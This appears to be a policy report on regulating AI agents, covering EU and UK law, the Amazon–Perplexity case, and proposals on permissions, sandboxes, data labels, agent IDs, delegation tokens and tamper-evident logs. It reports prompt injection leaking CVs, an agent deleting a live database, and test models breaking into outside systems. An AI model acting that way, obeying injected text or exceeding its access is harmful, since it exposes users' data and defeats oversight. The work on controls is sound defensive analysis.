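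The UK Treasury has acknowledged that the payment rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI" and is consulting on changes, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The rules on strong customer authentication typically make people prove who they are with two separate factors, such as a password and a phone. They assume that a person starts the payment. Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent for transactions by agents. So payment law clearly covers what the agent did here, but that doesn't settle who bears the £270.

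### Security duties for products and for organisations

Two EU cybersecurity laws add duties even when no personal data or high-risk use is involved. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, and the NIS2 Directive applies to organisations in important sectors.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a network. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that most AI agents fall within it. That may overstate the Act's reach, because it applies to products and generally not to services that customers use only through a web browser. If the hiring assistant comes with an app, the Act covers the app and any of the vendor's servers that the app needs to work, but it probably doesn't cover an assistant that runs entirely in the browser.

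From December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell covered products with secure default settings, protect them against unauthorised access, limit the ways an attacker can reach them, and supply security updates. Products must also be able to record relevant internal activity, including access to data, although users can switch this off. These duties come close to regulating an agent's execution environment. A high-risk AI system that meets them counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

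The duty to report has applied since September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to the national cyber-incident team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The hidden line in the applicant's email arguably exploited a vulnerability in the agent. If so, the vendor must report it even if only one customer lost CVs. Vendors may resist this reading because every agent that reads email is vulnerable to prompt injection to some degree, so they could end up reporting constantly.

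NIS2 applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital services. They must manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and report significant incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The law firm Steptoe says these organisations may need to include their agents in this risk management. An incident can fall under NIS2 even if there was no attacker, so a hospital would probably have to report it if an agent deleted its live database, as the coding agent did at PocketOS. The employer in the hiring case has no duties under NIS2 unless it works in one of the sectors the law covers. Banks and other financial firms have similar duties under a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

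### When software causes damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, so there are no judgments on agents yet.

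Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. If a personal assistant wiped someone's only copies of their family photographs, the owner could claim, but PocketOS couldn't, because it is a company and lost business data. A rejected job applicant has usually suffered none of these kinds of damage. The shopper who paid £300 for ink hasn't either, because a purely financial loss doesn't count.

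Manufacturers have long been able to argue that a defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. The revised directive keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing security update that is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates has that control. Most agent vendors can, so they could rarely use this defence for a faulty update.

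The directive also handles changes in an agent's behaviour over time better than the AI Act does, because nobody has to identify when the agent's memory turned it into a different product. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to learn after it is sold, and the recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

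Liability is harder to assign when a third-party tool fails. A manufacturer is liable for another company's component if it authorised or consented to the connection. According to the recitals, merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. Suppose a user connects the personal assistant to an outside file-cleaning service, and the service misreports which folders are duplicates, so the assistant deletes the wrong ones. The vendor could argue that it only made the connection possible. The user would reply that an agent sold for its ability to work with any tool should be able to handle a wrong answer from one, so the agent itself was defective from the start. The user probably has the better argument when deletion is permanent and the agent didn't ask first.

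Companies, and people with other kinds of loss, have to rely on contracts and national negligence law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault and causation easier to prove in such cases, but it has withdrawn the proposal, as AIhub notes.

### Whether an agent can trespass

The leading case on an agent's access to someone else's computers is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser contains a shopping agent called the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and a similar California statute. An earlier ruling helped Amazon's case. According to Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2016 that Facebook could withdraw a company's access even though Facebook users had willingly shared their passwords with that company.

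In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court reasoned that if a website prohibits agents, continued access may be illegal even with the user's permission.

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. The hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that an agent is a tool, not a person. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. On this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon.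 The California claim failed for the same reason.

The ruling does not establish that agents can never trespass. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court was answering a new question on the facts presented to it. Many agents contact websites from the vendor's servers, and their vendors look more like the company that Facebook shut out. Amazon can also still set rules for its site in its terms of service.

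The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then returned to the district court, where it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store. If Amazon proves that Perplexity's servers played a more direct part, the August reasoning may no longer protect Perplexity.

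The decision could make it harder to sue over the 2026 testing incidents, in which models under test entered the systems of outside companies. A shopper who sends the Assistant to Amazon means to use Amazon. But if nobody at a developer meant the model to leave the test, and the model is only a tool, it is hard to say who intentionally accessed the victim's servers. The victim could argue that the developer's staff did set the model to hack and only failed to control where. A negligence claim wouldn't require intent, but US courts often refuse to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, such as the cost of investigating a break-in.

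The ICO's enquiries into agent testing had also produced no finding against a developer by early October, as Neely notes.

### Proof, records and incentives

Financial licensing and the Cyber Resilience Act apply before anything goes wrong. Most of the other laws apply afterwards. They require someone to identify a defendant, show what happened and prove that it caused the loss, and each of these is harder when an agent took the actions.

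A business may not know whose agent it dealt with. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, examined visits by AI agents that it considered legitimate. In 97.7% of them, the agent gave no verified information about what it was or whom it represented (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). In a separate Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose has a commercial interest in the problem, and confidence is a poor measure of ability, but companies are more likely to overrate their records than underrate them.

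Causation is hard to prove even when everyone is identified, because each company in the hiring case can blame another for a wrong rejection. The UK regulators acknowledge, in a passage quoted by Wiggin, that cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility". Holding the employer liable for its agent's actions solves this for a claim against the employer, but it doesn't settle whether the employer can recover the money from the vendor.

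Defenders of existing law reply that liability gives companies a reason to build controls and keep records before anyone orders them to. There are signs of this. Ashurst thinks firms will have to map their supply chains and divide responsibility clearly by contract. Firms at a series of DRCF events suggested tiers of liability, checks on the identity of agents, and kill switches.

How well liability encourages companies to buy safety controls depends on how often claims succeed. Suppose a control costs a company €5,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a €1 million loss to its customers from 2% to 1%. The control is worth having because it prevents €10,000 of expected harm a year. But if only a quarter of such losses lead to a successful claim, the company saves just €2,500, so liability alone gives it no financial reason to buy the control. At least half would have to lead to a successful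 claim for the control to pay for itself. Reputation and insurance can narrow the gap between the harm prevented and the company's savings. A small vendor that such a claim would bankrupt has even less to gain from the control, because it could not pay the full claim anyway.

Detailed logs pose a problem because they can help the other side. The Product Liability Directive partly addresses this. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption.

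This gives a vendor good reason not to hide its logs but less reason to create them, because the duty to disclose covers evidence that the manufacturer has. A vendor that never recorded its agent's tool calls would have no record of them to disclose. The owner of the lost photographs could still rely on the presumption for complex cases. PocketOS, which can't use the directive, would have to prove its claim with whatever records it and its suppliers had chosen to keep.

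## Proposals to limit what an agent can reach and do

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent its agent's mistakes but no method for doing so. Several recent proposals offer methods that apply to what surrounds the model, mainly the permissions, tools and screens through which an agent acts. Under these proposals, a regulator would consider what an agent can do, as well as what its model generates and what its provider says it is for.

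### The case for looking beyond the model

Gardhouse and colleagues call the AI Act's approach "artifact-centric" because it treats a model or system as a finished object even though an agent's risks can change with each new tool. They also doubt that occasional checks equip regulators to step in.

Permissions are also easier to establish than purposes. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 106 AI uses in which experts could not settle the risk class of nearly 40%. An inspector who opens the hiring assistant's settings can quickly see whether it may send email to any address. The inspector can't tell from the settings whether the assistant ranks people fairly, so checking permissions can't replace the Act's other tests. Employers choose many of these settings, so a rule on permissions has to bind either thousands of employers or the vendors that set the defaults.

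Hacker and Holweg propose focusing oversight on the orchestration layer, which splits a job into parts, chooses an agent for each, passes information between them and determines when to pause for human input. Another language model often does this coordinating, and its mistakes can spread to every agent below it. Controls at this layer would also cover all of those agents. For high-risk uses, they want rules or guidance on how often someone must review an agent's work, what the review covers and how the company documents it.

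Hacker and Holweg also propose limits on what an agent can commit its user to. A law would list transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards, such as selling a company's core assets or making commitments above a set value, perhaps €1 million. For other transactions, companies would choose from standard grades of authority, which people would see as a traffic-light colour and other software would read as a certificate. They apply this to Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. The chatbot could have signalled that it sold ordinary tickets but couldn't grant discounts, and any discount it promised would have been void. That would protect the airline more than it would protect the passenger, who would have to notice the signal and know what it meant.

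Hacker and Holweg call for a "fundamental shift in oversight" but find "no major urgency" for reforming the AI Act. They consider a new legal category for agents that companies reuse in many products, such as a "person evaluator" for hiring, university admissions and medical triage. Dealing with such an agent's risks once, at the source, would be more efficient than leaving them to every customer. They decide against the category for now, partly because most of the risk comes from the underlying model and partly because cybersecurity and liability law already apply.

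Nugteren suggests that when the European Commission adds high-risk uses to the AI Act, as it has the power to do, it consider how sensitive an agent's tools are and whether the agent can start tasks without a prompt. An agent that only queries a search engine is very different from one with access to financial systems or communications. Under such a rule, a general assistant with access to a whole mailbox could be high-risk however it was marketed. That would close the gap for assistants that end up hiring people, but it could also make most office assistants high-risk, since email is one of the main reasons people buy them.

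### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has the clearest government statement of this approach. On 22 January 2026, its digital ministry launched a framework that it called the world's first comprehensive guide for companies on deploying agents responsibly (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, published a revised version in May after more than 60 companies commented.

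IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts: limiting risks from the start, keeping people accountable, using technical controls, and preparing users. It distinguishes what an agent's tools and permissions let it do (its "action-space") from how freely it decides what to do (its autonomy). A payroll program that follows fixed steps has little autonomy, but it can still move a lot of money. To judge how much harm an agent could do, companies should consider whether it sees sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

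The framework recommends limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. IMDA applies this to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls, and says the surrounding system should enforce approvals where possible. IMDA also advises against a single "all-powerful" agent and suggests using several agents with narrow roles instead.

One of the framework's case studies covers Dayos, a company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such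 as security changes. Even with these limits, Dayos saved $121,000 a year in software licences. But the case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos put each type of request in the right group.

Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Each organisation decides how much remaining risk is tolerable. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for model developers lists measures for safer "agent ecosystems", such as communication protocols and incident monitoring, without requiring any of them. In the EU, binding limits on an agent's access come mainly from general security duties, such as those in the GDPR and, from December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act.

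### Taking access away

Least privilege starts with a list of what each agent may read, change or send. Software outside the model checks every tool call against the list and blocks any call the list doesn't allow, whatever the model has written. IMDA adds that permissions should normally expire, that an agent shouldn't be able to pass them on, and that people shouldn't give an agent more access than they have themselves.

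People can use an agent to get around limits on their own access. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes a company agent with its own broad login. An employee who can't open a confidential file asks the agent to fetch it, and the agent does. The remedy is to give the agent a token that carries only the rights of the person asking. In the hiring case, this would stop someone in sales from getting a candidate's CV through the assistant.

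An agent can misuse the access it needs for its job, and it can also use another program's access. Goel gives the example of a coding agent that has no production passwords but can start an automated pipeline that has them. Whoever sets the agent's permissions therefore has to account for what its tools can do on its behalf.

An isolated environment, or sandbox, contains only the files and connections that a task needs. Any damage the agent does there stays inside the sandbox, and the agent can't reach passwords kept elsewhere. Terminal 3, another of IMDA's case studies, goes further by keeping salaries and bank details from its payroll agent. Protected hardware stores the data and does the calculations, and the agent sees only reference codes, so it can't leak the salaries.

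A sandbox limits the damage from a prompt injection but doesn't prevent one. It can also have security flaws, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Isolation also makes an agent less useful, because some legitimate jobs need the systems it blocks access to.

Permitted-tool lists name the services an agent may contact. IMDA recommends them for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. The drug company MSD applies a similar rule to agents built into software it buys. By default, it allows each agent to work only within its vendor's products, because the vendor may not have tested the agent with other companies' products.

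A list of allowed tools does little to limit an agent if it includes a command line or a whole computer, because the agent can do almost anything with those. Software therefore has to check what goes into a tool as well as the tool's name. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy does this for commands that a developer has already approved. If the developer has allowed a command that fetches documentation, and a later version of that command also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

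Goel tested four controls on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools, including a command line and web requests. Each scenario ran ten times without its control and ten times with it, for 80 runs in all. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading secrets or sending them out.

| What went wrong | Control | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
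|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used the command line when it only needed to read and write files | Permitted-tool list | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The agent followed instructions hidden in a file | Content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The agent read secrets stored in its environment | Removal of the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A script sent secrets out | Policy check on scripts | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

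The content filter did worst because it had to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate text. It also added almost 54 minutes of running time, mostly through retries. The permitted-tool list lowered the number of completed tasks from seven to six, and the other controls didn't lower it.

These results favour removing access over filtering text, but they are weak evidence about how often the controls would fail in practice. A control that fails in a quarter of runs would still show no failures in ten runs about 6% of the time. Goel also designed each control for the scenario it was tested on, and no attacker tried to get around it. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration and doesn't claim that the rates apply elsewhere.

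### Following the data

Removing access doesn't help when an agent needs sensitive data for one step but must keep it out of the next. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give the example of a calendar agent. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague the reason for the appointment in an email explaining the change. The agent has permission to read the calendar and send email, and nobody has attacked it.

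The proposed solution is information-flow control, an established security technique. Each piece of data carries a label, such as "private", and anything derived from it inherits a label at least as strict. Before each tool call, software checks the labels and applies a rule that blocks the data flow, allows it without asking the user, asks the user whether to allow it, or requires it. A rule that requires a flow could make a calendar agent notify everyone whose meeting it has moved.

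To supply these labels, Doshi and colleagues would extend MCP so that every tool declares what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can probably rely on these declarations for tools it built itself. For third-party tools, it would need certification or a list of trusted vendors. A wrong label would let private data through while people believed the system was blocking it.

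Doshi and colleagues tested the idea only in a formal model. They described the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for specifying software, and used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program soon found a sequence that leaked private data when the model left out the rules, but found none when it included them. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. This proves that the rules work in the model, for the tools it includes and for sequences up to the set length. The researchers left building software to enforce the rules on a real agent for future work.

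The hiring inbox would be harder to handle than the calendar. The assistant compares 200 CVs to decide whether to reject an applicant, so the rejection email would inherit the privacy labels of all 200, and a strict rule would block it. The employer would need an exception for a standard letter that reveals only the outcome. The rule would still block a personalised explanation of why someone else was better, which is probably right but makes the assistant less helpful.

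### Caps, approvals and undoing

Enforcing a cap requires only a set limit and a system that keeps count. If the shopper in the earlier example had given the agent a payment card with a £30 limit per order, the card company would have refused the £300 order for printer ink. The card would also need a limit on total spending, because ten £30 orders would also cost £300. Terminal 3's payroll agent has a limit on the total monthly transfer, which the human resources director sets before each run.

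Capping the number of steps works less well, because a single step can do a lot of harm. A low limit can also stop a job at a bad moment, for example after the assistant has taken away a candidate's interview slot but before it has offered another.

IMDA suggests requiring human approval for payments, permanent deletion and messages to other people, and for unusual behaviour such as opening a database unrelated to the task. The approval request should be short and state the risk. If nobody is available to give approval, the system should refuse the action.

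The person approving an action needs to see what the agent will actually do. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, which helps people who can't read them. For an email, the surrounding software can show the real recipients and attachments, so the recruiter doesn't have to rely on the assistant's description.

Interruption and rollback apply after the agent has started. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish interrupting an agent from taking over its work, but leave open whether an interrupted agent should stop immediately or finish its current step. That probably depends on the step, since a half-finished database update can be worse than a complete one.

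Rollback requires a copy of the earlier state, stored where the agent can't delete it. It doesn't block anything, and it can't undo what has already left the company's systems, as with the 180 rejections. Its main drawbacks are the extra storage and the delay when the system queues actions so that someone can cancel them.

### The hiring inbox with fewer permissions

Together, these controls would give the hiring assistant a much smaller set of permissions.

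| Task | What the assistant may do | What software refuses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read applications | Open the folder for this vacancy | The rest of the mailbox | The hidden line still reaches the model |
| Search the web | View profiles on named professional networks | All other sites | A profile may be out of date or belong to someone else |
| Get scores | Send skills and experience to one approved service | Names, photographs and other services | The score may be wrong or unfair |
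| Save notes | Write to a store for this vacancy, which the employer later deletes | Access to notes on other vacancies | A wrong note affects the rest of the round |
| Draft replies | Fill in one standard letter for each applicant | New addresses and attachments | The letter may reject the wrong person |
| Send replies | Send letters that the recruiter has released | Anything unreleased | The recruiter may release them without checking |

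These limits would have prevented the leak of the 199 CVs. The limit on web searches helps as much as the limits on email, because an assistant that is allowed to open any link could send out a candidate's details by requesting a page whose address contains them.

The employer could make it harder for the hidden line to distort the ranking by dividing the job between two agents. One would read each CV separately and fill in fixed fields, such as qualifications and years of experience, and the other would rank the applicants from those fields alone. The hidden line could still distort its author's own fields, but the ranking agent would not read it, and the agent reading that CV would have no other CVs to leak. IMDA recommends structured formats between agents because they carry fewer unintended instructions than free text.

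The fixed fields would make the assistant worse at recognising unusual careers. X0PA, which sells recruitment agents and contributed a case study to IMDA, already trains users to expect that the agents may misread career paths and evaluate candidates with little history less reliably. Its customers' staff make the shortlisting and final selection decisions. The employer in the example would similarly lose some of the convenience of telling the assistant to "clear the hiring inbox".

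### Rules for what the user sees

Feng and colleagues propose regulating the user interface. Lawmakers already do this elsewhere, for example by requiring an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Interface rules can also force changes to the agent itself, because a company that must offer a working "pause" button has to build an agent that can pause.

They examined 22 publicly available agent systems and identified six design patterns that a regulator could require.

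| Pattern | What the user gets | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step account of the agent's work | The stated reasoning may not match the real cause of an action |
| Control transfer | A way to pause the agent or take over | It may be unclear what to do with unfinished actions |
| Watch mode | An agent that requires supervision, and collects less information, on sensitive sites | People can watch without paying attention |
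| Custom rules | Settings for how the agent acts and when it must ask | Rules may be vague, or someone may use them to switch off safeguards |
| Editable memory | A way to see, correct and delete what the agent remembers | Companies can hide it deep in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is isolated, and whether the isolation is holding | Nobody has settled how to measure this |

Companies have commercial reasons to offer some of these features, since people find an agent easier to use when they can follow its work. Feng and colleagues would therefore start with the features companies have least reason to build. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning, but few show whether its sandbox is intact. The researchers would also have AI safety institutes and independent evaluators check that each feature works as expected, and test its effects on users in case it backfires.

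Their study shows that these designs exist and that regulators could plausibly require them, but it didn't measure whether they prevent harm. The designs would also mainly help the person at the screen. Editable memory would let the recruiter find and delete a note calling a candidate "not suitable for technical roles", but the candidate can't see the recruiter's screen. An agent that works overnight may have nobody watching it. Interface rules can therefore support limits on access but can't replace them.

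### Costs, rigid rules and large platforms

Some critics doubt that agents need new rules of this kind. Desai and Riedl argue that modern software already separates the program making a request from the server that answers it, and that this arguably constrains agents more strongly than the law constrains human agents, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. A server can refuse any request, but PocketOS's cloud provider deleted the live database because the agent's token allowed it. The infrastructure protects people only if someone configures it to, and a law can require companies to do so.

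Hacker and Holweg worry that another layer of rules would be costly for small companies that build agents on other companies' models. Narrow permissions can also make an agent less useful. Stability Solutions gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible so that they can, for example, warn engineers planning an upgrade about a marketing campaign. But its first public-facing agent has a specially selected set of data, and employees check each outside message before the agent receives it. It seems sensible to spend money on controls for the public agent, because strangers can send it instructions much more easily.

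Detailed rules may also become outdated. A law that required lists of permitted tools would do little to limit an agent whose only tool is a whole computer. IMDA notes that current authorisation systems usually have fixed permissions, whereas agents in complex settings may need permissions that change with the task. Singapore could revise its guidance within four months because it is voluntary, but a statute would take far longer to amend. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a result and leaving the method to guidance. For example, a law could require that software outside the model be able to block any irreversible action.

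Doshi and colleagues doubt that any method can secure a general-purpose agent well, because nobody can state precise safety requirements for a system meant to do everything. They prefer agents built for one task. If they are right, strict limits would push companies from general assistants towards narrower products. Employers might accept that more readily than people who want one assistant for every part of their lives.

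People can also get so used to approval requests that they stop reading them. IMDA suggests measuring how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate may mean that the recruiter isn't reading or that the assistant is usually right. The employer could find out which by occasionally including a proposal that is clearly wrong. Asking for approval less often would help more. Doshi and colleagues would let safe flows proceed, block unacceptable ones and ask people only about the rest, but someone would have to decide in advance which flows are safe.

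Access limits may also favour large platforms. If companies allow only tools from trusted vendors, a new supplier has to earn that trust before it can find customers. A rule like MSD's favours vendors whose products already cover most of a company's work. A platform could also cite security when it blocks a competitor's agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people should ordinarily be able to use online services through an agent they have authorised. The agent would have to disclose whom it acts for and why. The platform would have to disclose how it treats agents and justify any restriction by pointing to actual or reasonably expected harm.

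That test would suit the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Amazon could still block an agent for putting customers' accounts at risk, but not simply for competing with Amazon's own services. By contrast, an employer that limits its own assistant is protecting its own data and the people who entrusted it with theirs. A law could therefore let employers restrict their own agents freely while requiring large platforms to justify restrictions on other people's agents.

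## Proposals to identify agents and record what they did

Even with limits on access, the scoring service could confuse one candidate's CV with another's. To find out what happened, an outsider, such as a candidate's lawyer or a data-protection authority, would need to establish that an agent acted, whose agent it was, who gave it authority, and which steps led to the harm.

In the hiring inbox, an outsider could establish almost none of this. The assistant uses the recruiter's login, so the mail provider's records look the same whether the recruiter or the assistant sent a rejection. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and notes that agents often do it in ways that outside services can't see. Other clues are also weak. An internet address can change, or several people can share it. An access token, the code software uses to log in to a service, usually identifies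 a user or a device. Each service issues its own tokens, so they can't link an agent's actions across services.

### Giving each agent an identifier

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. Two instances of the same product can behave differently, for example because only one has read a hidden instruction. The ID would contain a unique code and could include safety documentation, past incidents, and links to any agents that the instance created or that created it.

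In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, someone tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates several sub-agents that run on different companies' systems. Each sub-agent gives its ID to the phone company, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time.

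An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures deal with the first two, but guarding against the third requires a secure link between the ID and the agent's outputs. If that link fails, a copied ID could lead investigators to an innocent user, so they shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

The session-based definition also leaves out memory. If a note the assistant saved in March influenced a rejection in May, two instances contributed to the decision. The May record would need to identify the instance that wrote the note.

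*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Chan wrote with a different group, adds "identity binding", which connects an agent to a person or company who can be held legally responsible, as a number plate connects a car to its keeper. The name needn't be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when someone has a legal claim. An ID could also carry certificates, such as one stating that the agent deletes sensitive data after use. But certifiers can be careless, and the paper cites evidence that websites with a TRUSTe privacy certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

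IDs are useful only if other parties ask for them. Chan and colleagues would start with large payments and services that contact people, and recommend limited experiments instead of a universal requirement. A service could let in agents without IDs but slow them down. People who run their own agents would need an easy way to get an ID, perhaps from a free issuer like Let's Encrypt, which provides security certificates for websites.

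However, nothing forces an agent that breaks into a server to present its ID. When the models under test entered companies' systems in 2026, IDs would have helped those companies little unless the developers' software had attached one to everything the models sent.

### Authority that narrows at each hand-over

An ID can show whose agent it is without showing what that person allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens, based on the technology that lets people log in to other websites with a Google account. One token identifies the user. Another identifies the agent and can list its limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token that specifies what the agent may do and when its authority expires. The delegation token refers to the other two, so nobody can attach it to another agent. A service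 can check all three through the identity provider, the company that handles the login.

The permissions can cover tasks or resources. South and colleagues would rely mainly on resource permissions, because ordinary software can enforce "read this folder" but not "draft a fair shortlist". A language model could translate a user's plain instructions into such rules for the user to approve, but it could mistranslate them, and the user might miss the error in a long list.

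When one agent passes work to another, it should pass on its limits too. Suppose the employer uses such tokens in the hiring inbox. The recruiter can read the whole mailbox but authorises the assistant to handle only one vacancy, and the assistant gives a second agent only enough authority to score one applicant.

| Party | What it receives | What it can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|
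| Assistant's software | Authority to read applications for one vacancy, request scores and draft replies until 18:00 | The recruiter signed the delegation and it is still valid | Whether the recruiter expected candidates' details to leave the company |
| Scoring service | Authority to score one applicant's skills and experience, once | The request comes from this assistant, for this recruiter, within these limits | Whether the details are accurate and the applicant knows about the service |
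| Employer | Copies of both delegations and the service's receipt | The assistant passed on no more authority than it had | What the service did with the details afterwards |
| Candidate | A rejection with the assistant's ID | The employer's assistant sent it | Anything about the earlier steps |

These limits work only where someone checks them. The scoring service could refuse a request that went beyond the delegation, but a stranger's mailbox would accept 199 forwarded CVs without a token, so the employer's software would have to stop that email. A token also can't prevent the scoring service from keeping the details it receives.

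Delegations could still settle some legal disputes. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the law can hold people to what their agent reasonably seemed authorised to do, even if they never authorised it. South and colleagues think it is unclear how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents. If the other party can check the agent's actual authority, it has less need to rely on appearances.

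Payment companies have since built similar tools. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants verify agents. The shopper whose agent spent £300 on printer ink could use a signed mandate for £30 to show what they had agreed to.

*Provable Authority* proposes checking a company's agents against the same record of authority as its employees. Before each transaction, the system would set aside the amount from the agent's remaining budget and issue a single-use credential, so that two simultaneous orders couldn't both spend the last £30.

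### Logs that show tampering

A delegation records what an agent was allowed to do, and an action log records what it did. The company that runs the agent can usually edit an ordinary log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a safeguard called a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data, like a fingerprint. In practice, any change to the data produces a different hash. Each log entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its content:

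hash(n) = H(hash(n − 1), n, content(n))

Here, H is the function that computes the hash. Suppose the vendor changes entry 512 after a complaint. The entry no longer matches its hash. If the vendor replaces that hash, entry 513 no longer matches its own, and so on to the end of the log. The vendor could recompute all of these hashes, but an outsider who already had a copy of the latest one would notice. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets companies save the latest hash in outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

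A hash chain protects only the entries that someone recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that when a company leaves out an action, none of its existing entries change, so every check still succeeds. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but its result for omissions matches the proof.

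Proving that an agent broke a rule is therefore easier than proving that it didn't. One authenticated record of a forbidden action and a complete record of what the agent was allowed to do can prove a violation. To prove that the assistant never sent a CV to a stranger, the employer would need independent records that would have shown any such email. The vendor's log can't prove this, however well the vendor protects it.

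### A sample entry

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) outlines the fields that an action log would need. The invented entry below adapts them to record the hiring assistant's request for a score.

| Field | Sample value | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 512, following from 498 (reading the CV) | Links the step to the one that led to it |
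| Time | 3 March, 10:21:07 | Allows comparison with other companies' logs |
| User | Recruiter R-14, for the employer | Identifies who set the task |
| Agent | Hiring assistant 3.2, instance 8c41 | Identifies the exact version and session |
| Authority | Delegation D-77, valid until 18:00 | Shows whether the step was allowed |
| Action | Request a score from the approved service | Shows what the assistant tried to do |
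| Material used | CV of applicant A-117, from an outside email, marked untrusted | Shows where a hidden instruction could have entered |
| Data sent | Skills and experience, hash 9b2e… | Confirms whether a saved copy is the one sent |
| Result | Score of 41 out of 100, receipt S-9035 | Leads to the service's own records |
| Reversible | No | Shows whether the step needed more care |
| Previous hash | 71c0… | Reveals a missing or altered entry |
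| This entry's hash | e4a8… | Reveals changes to this entry |

### Reconstructing the rejection

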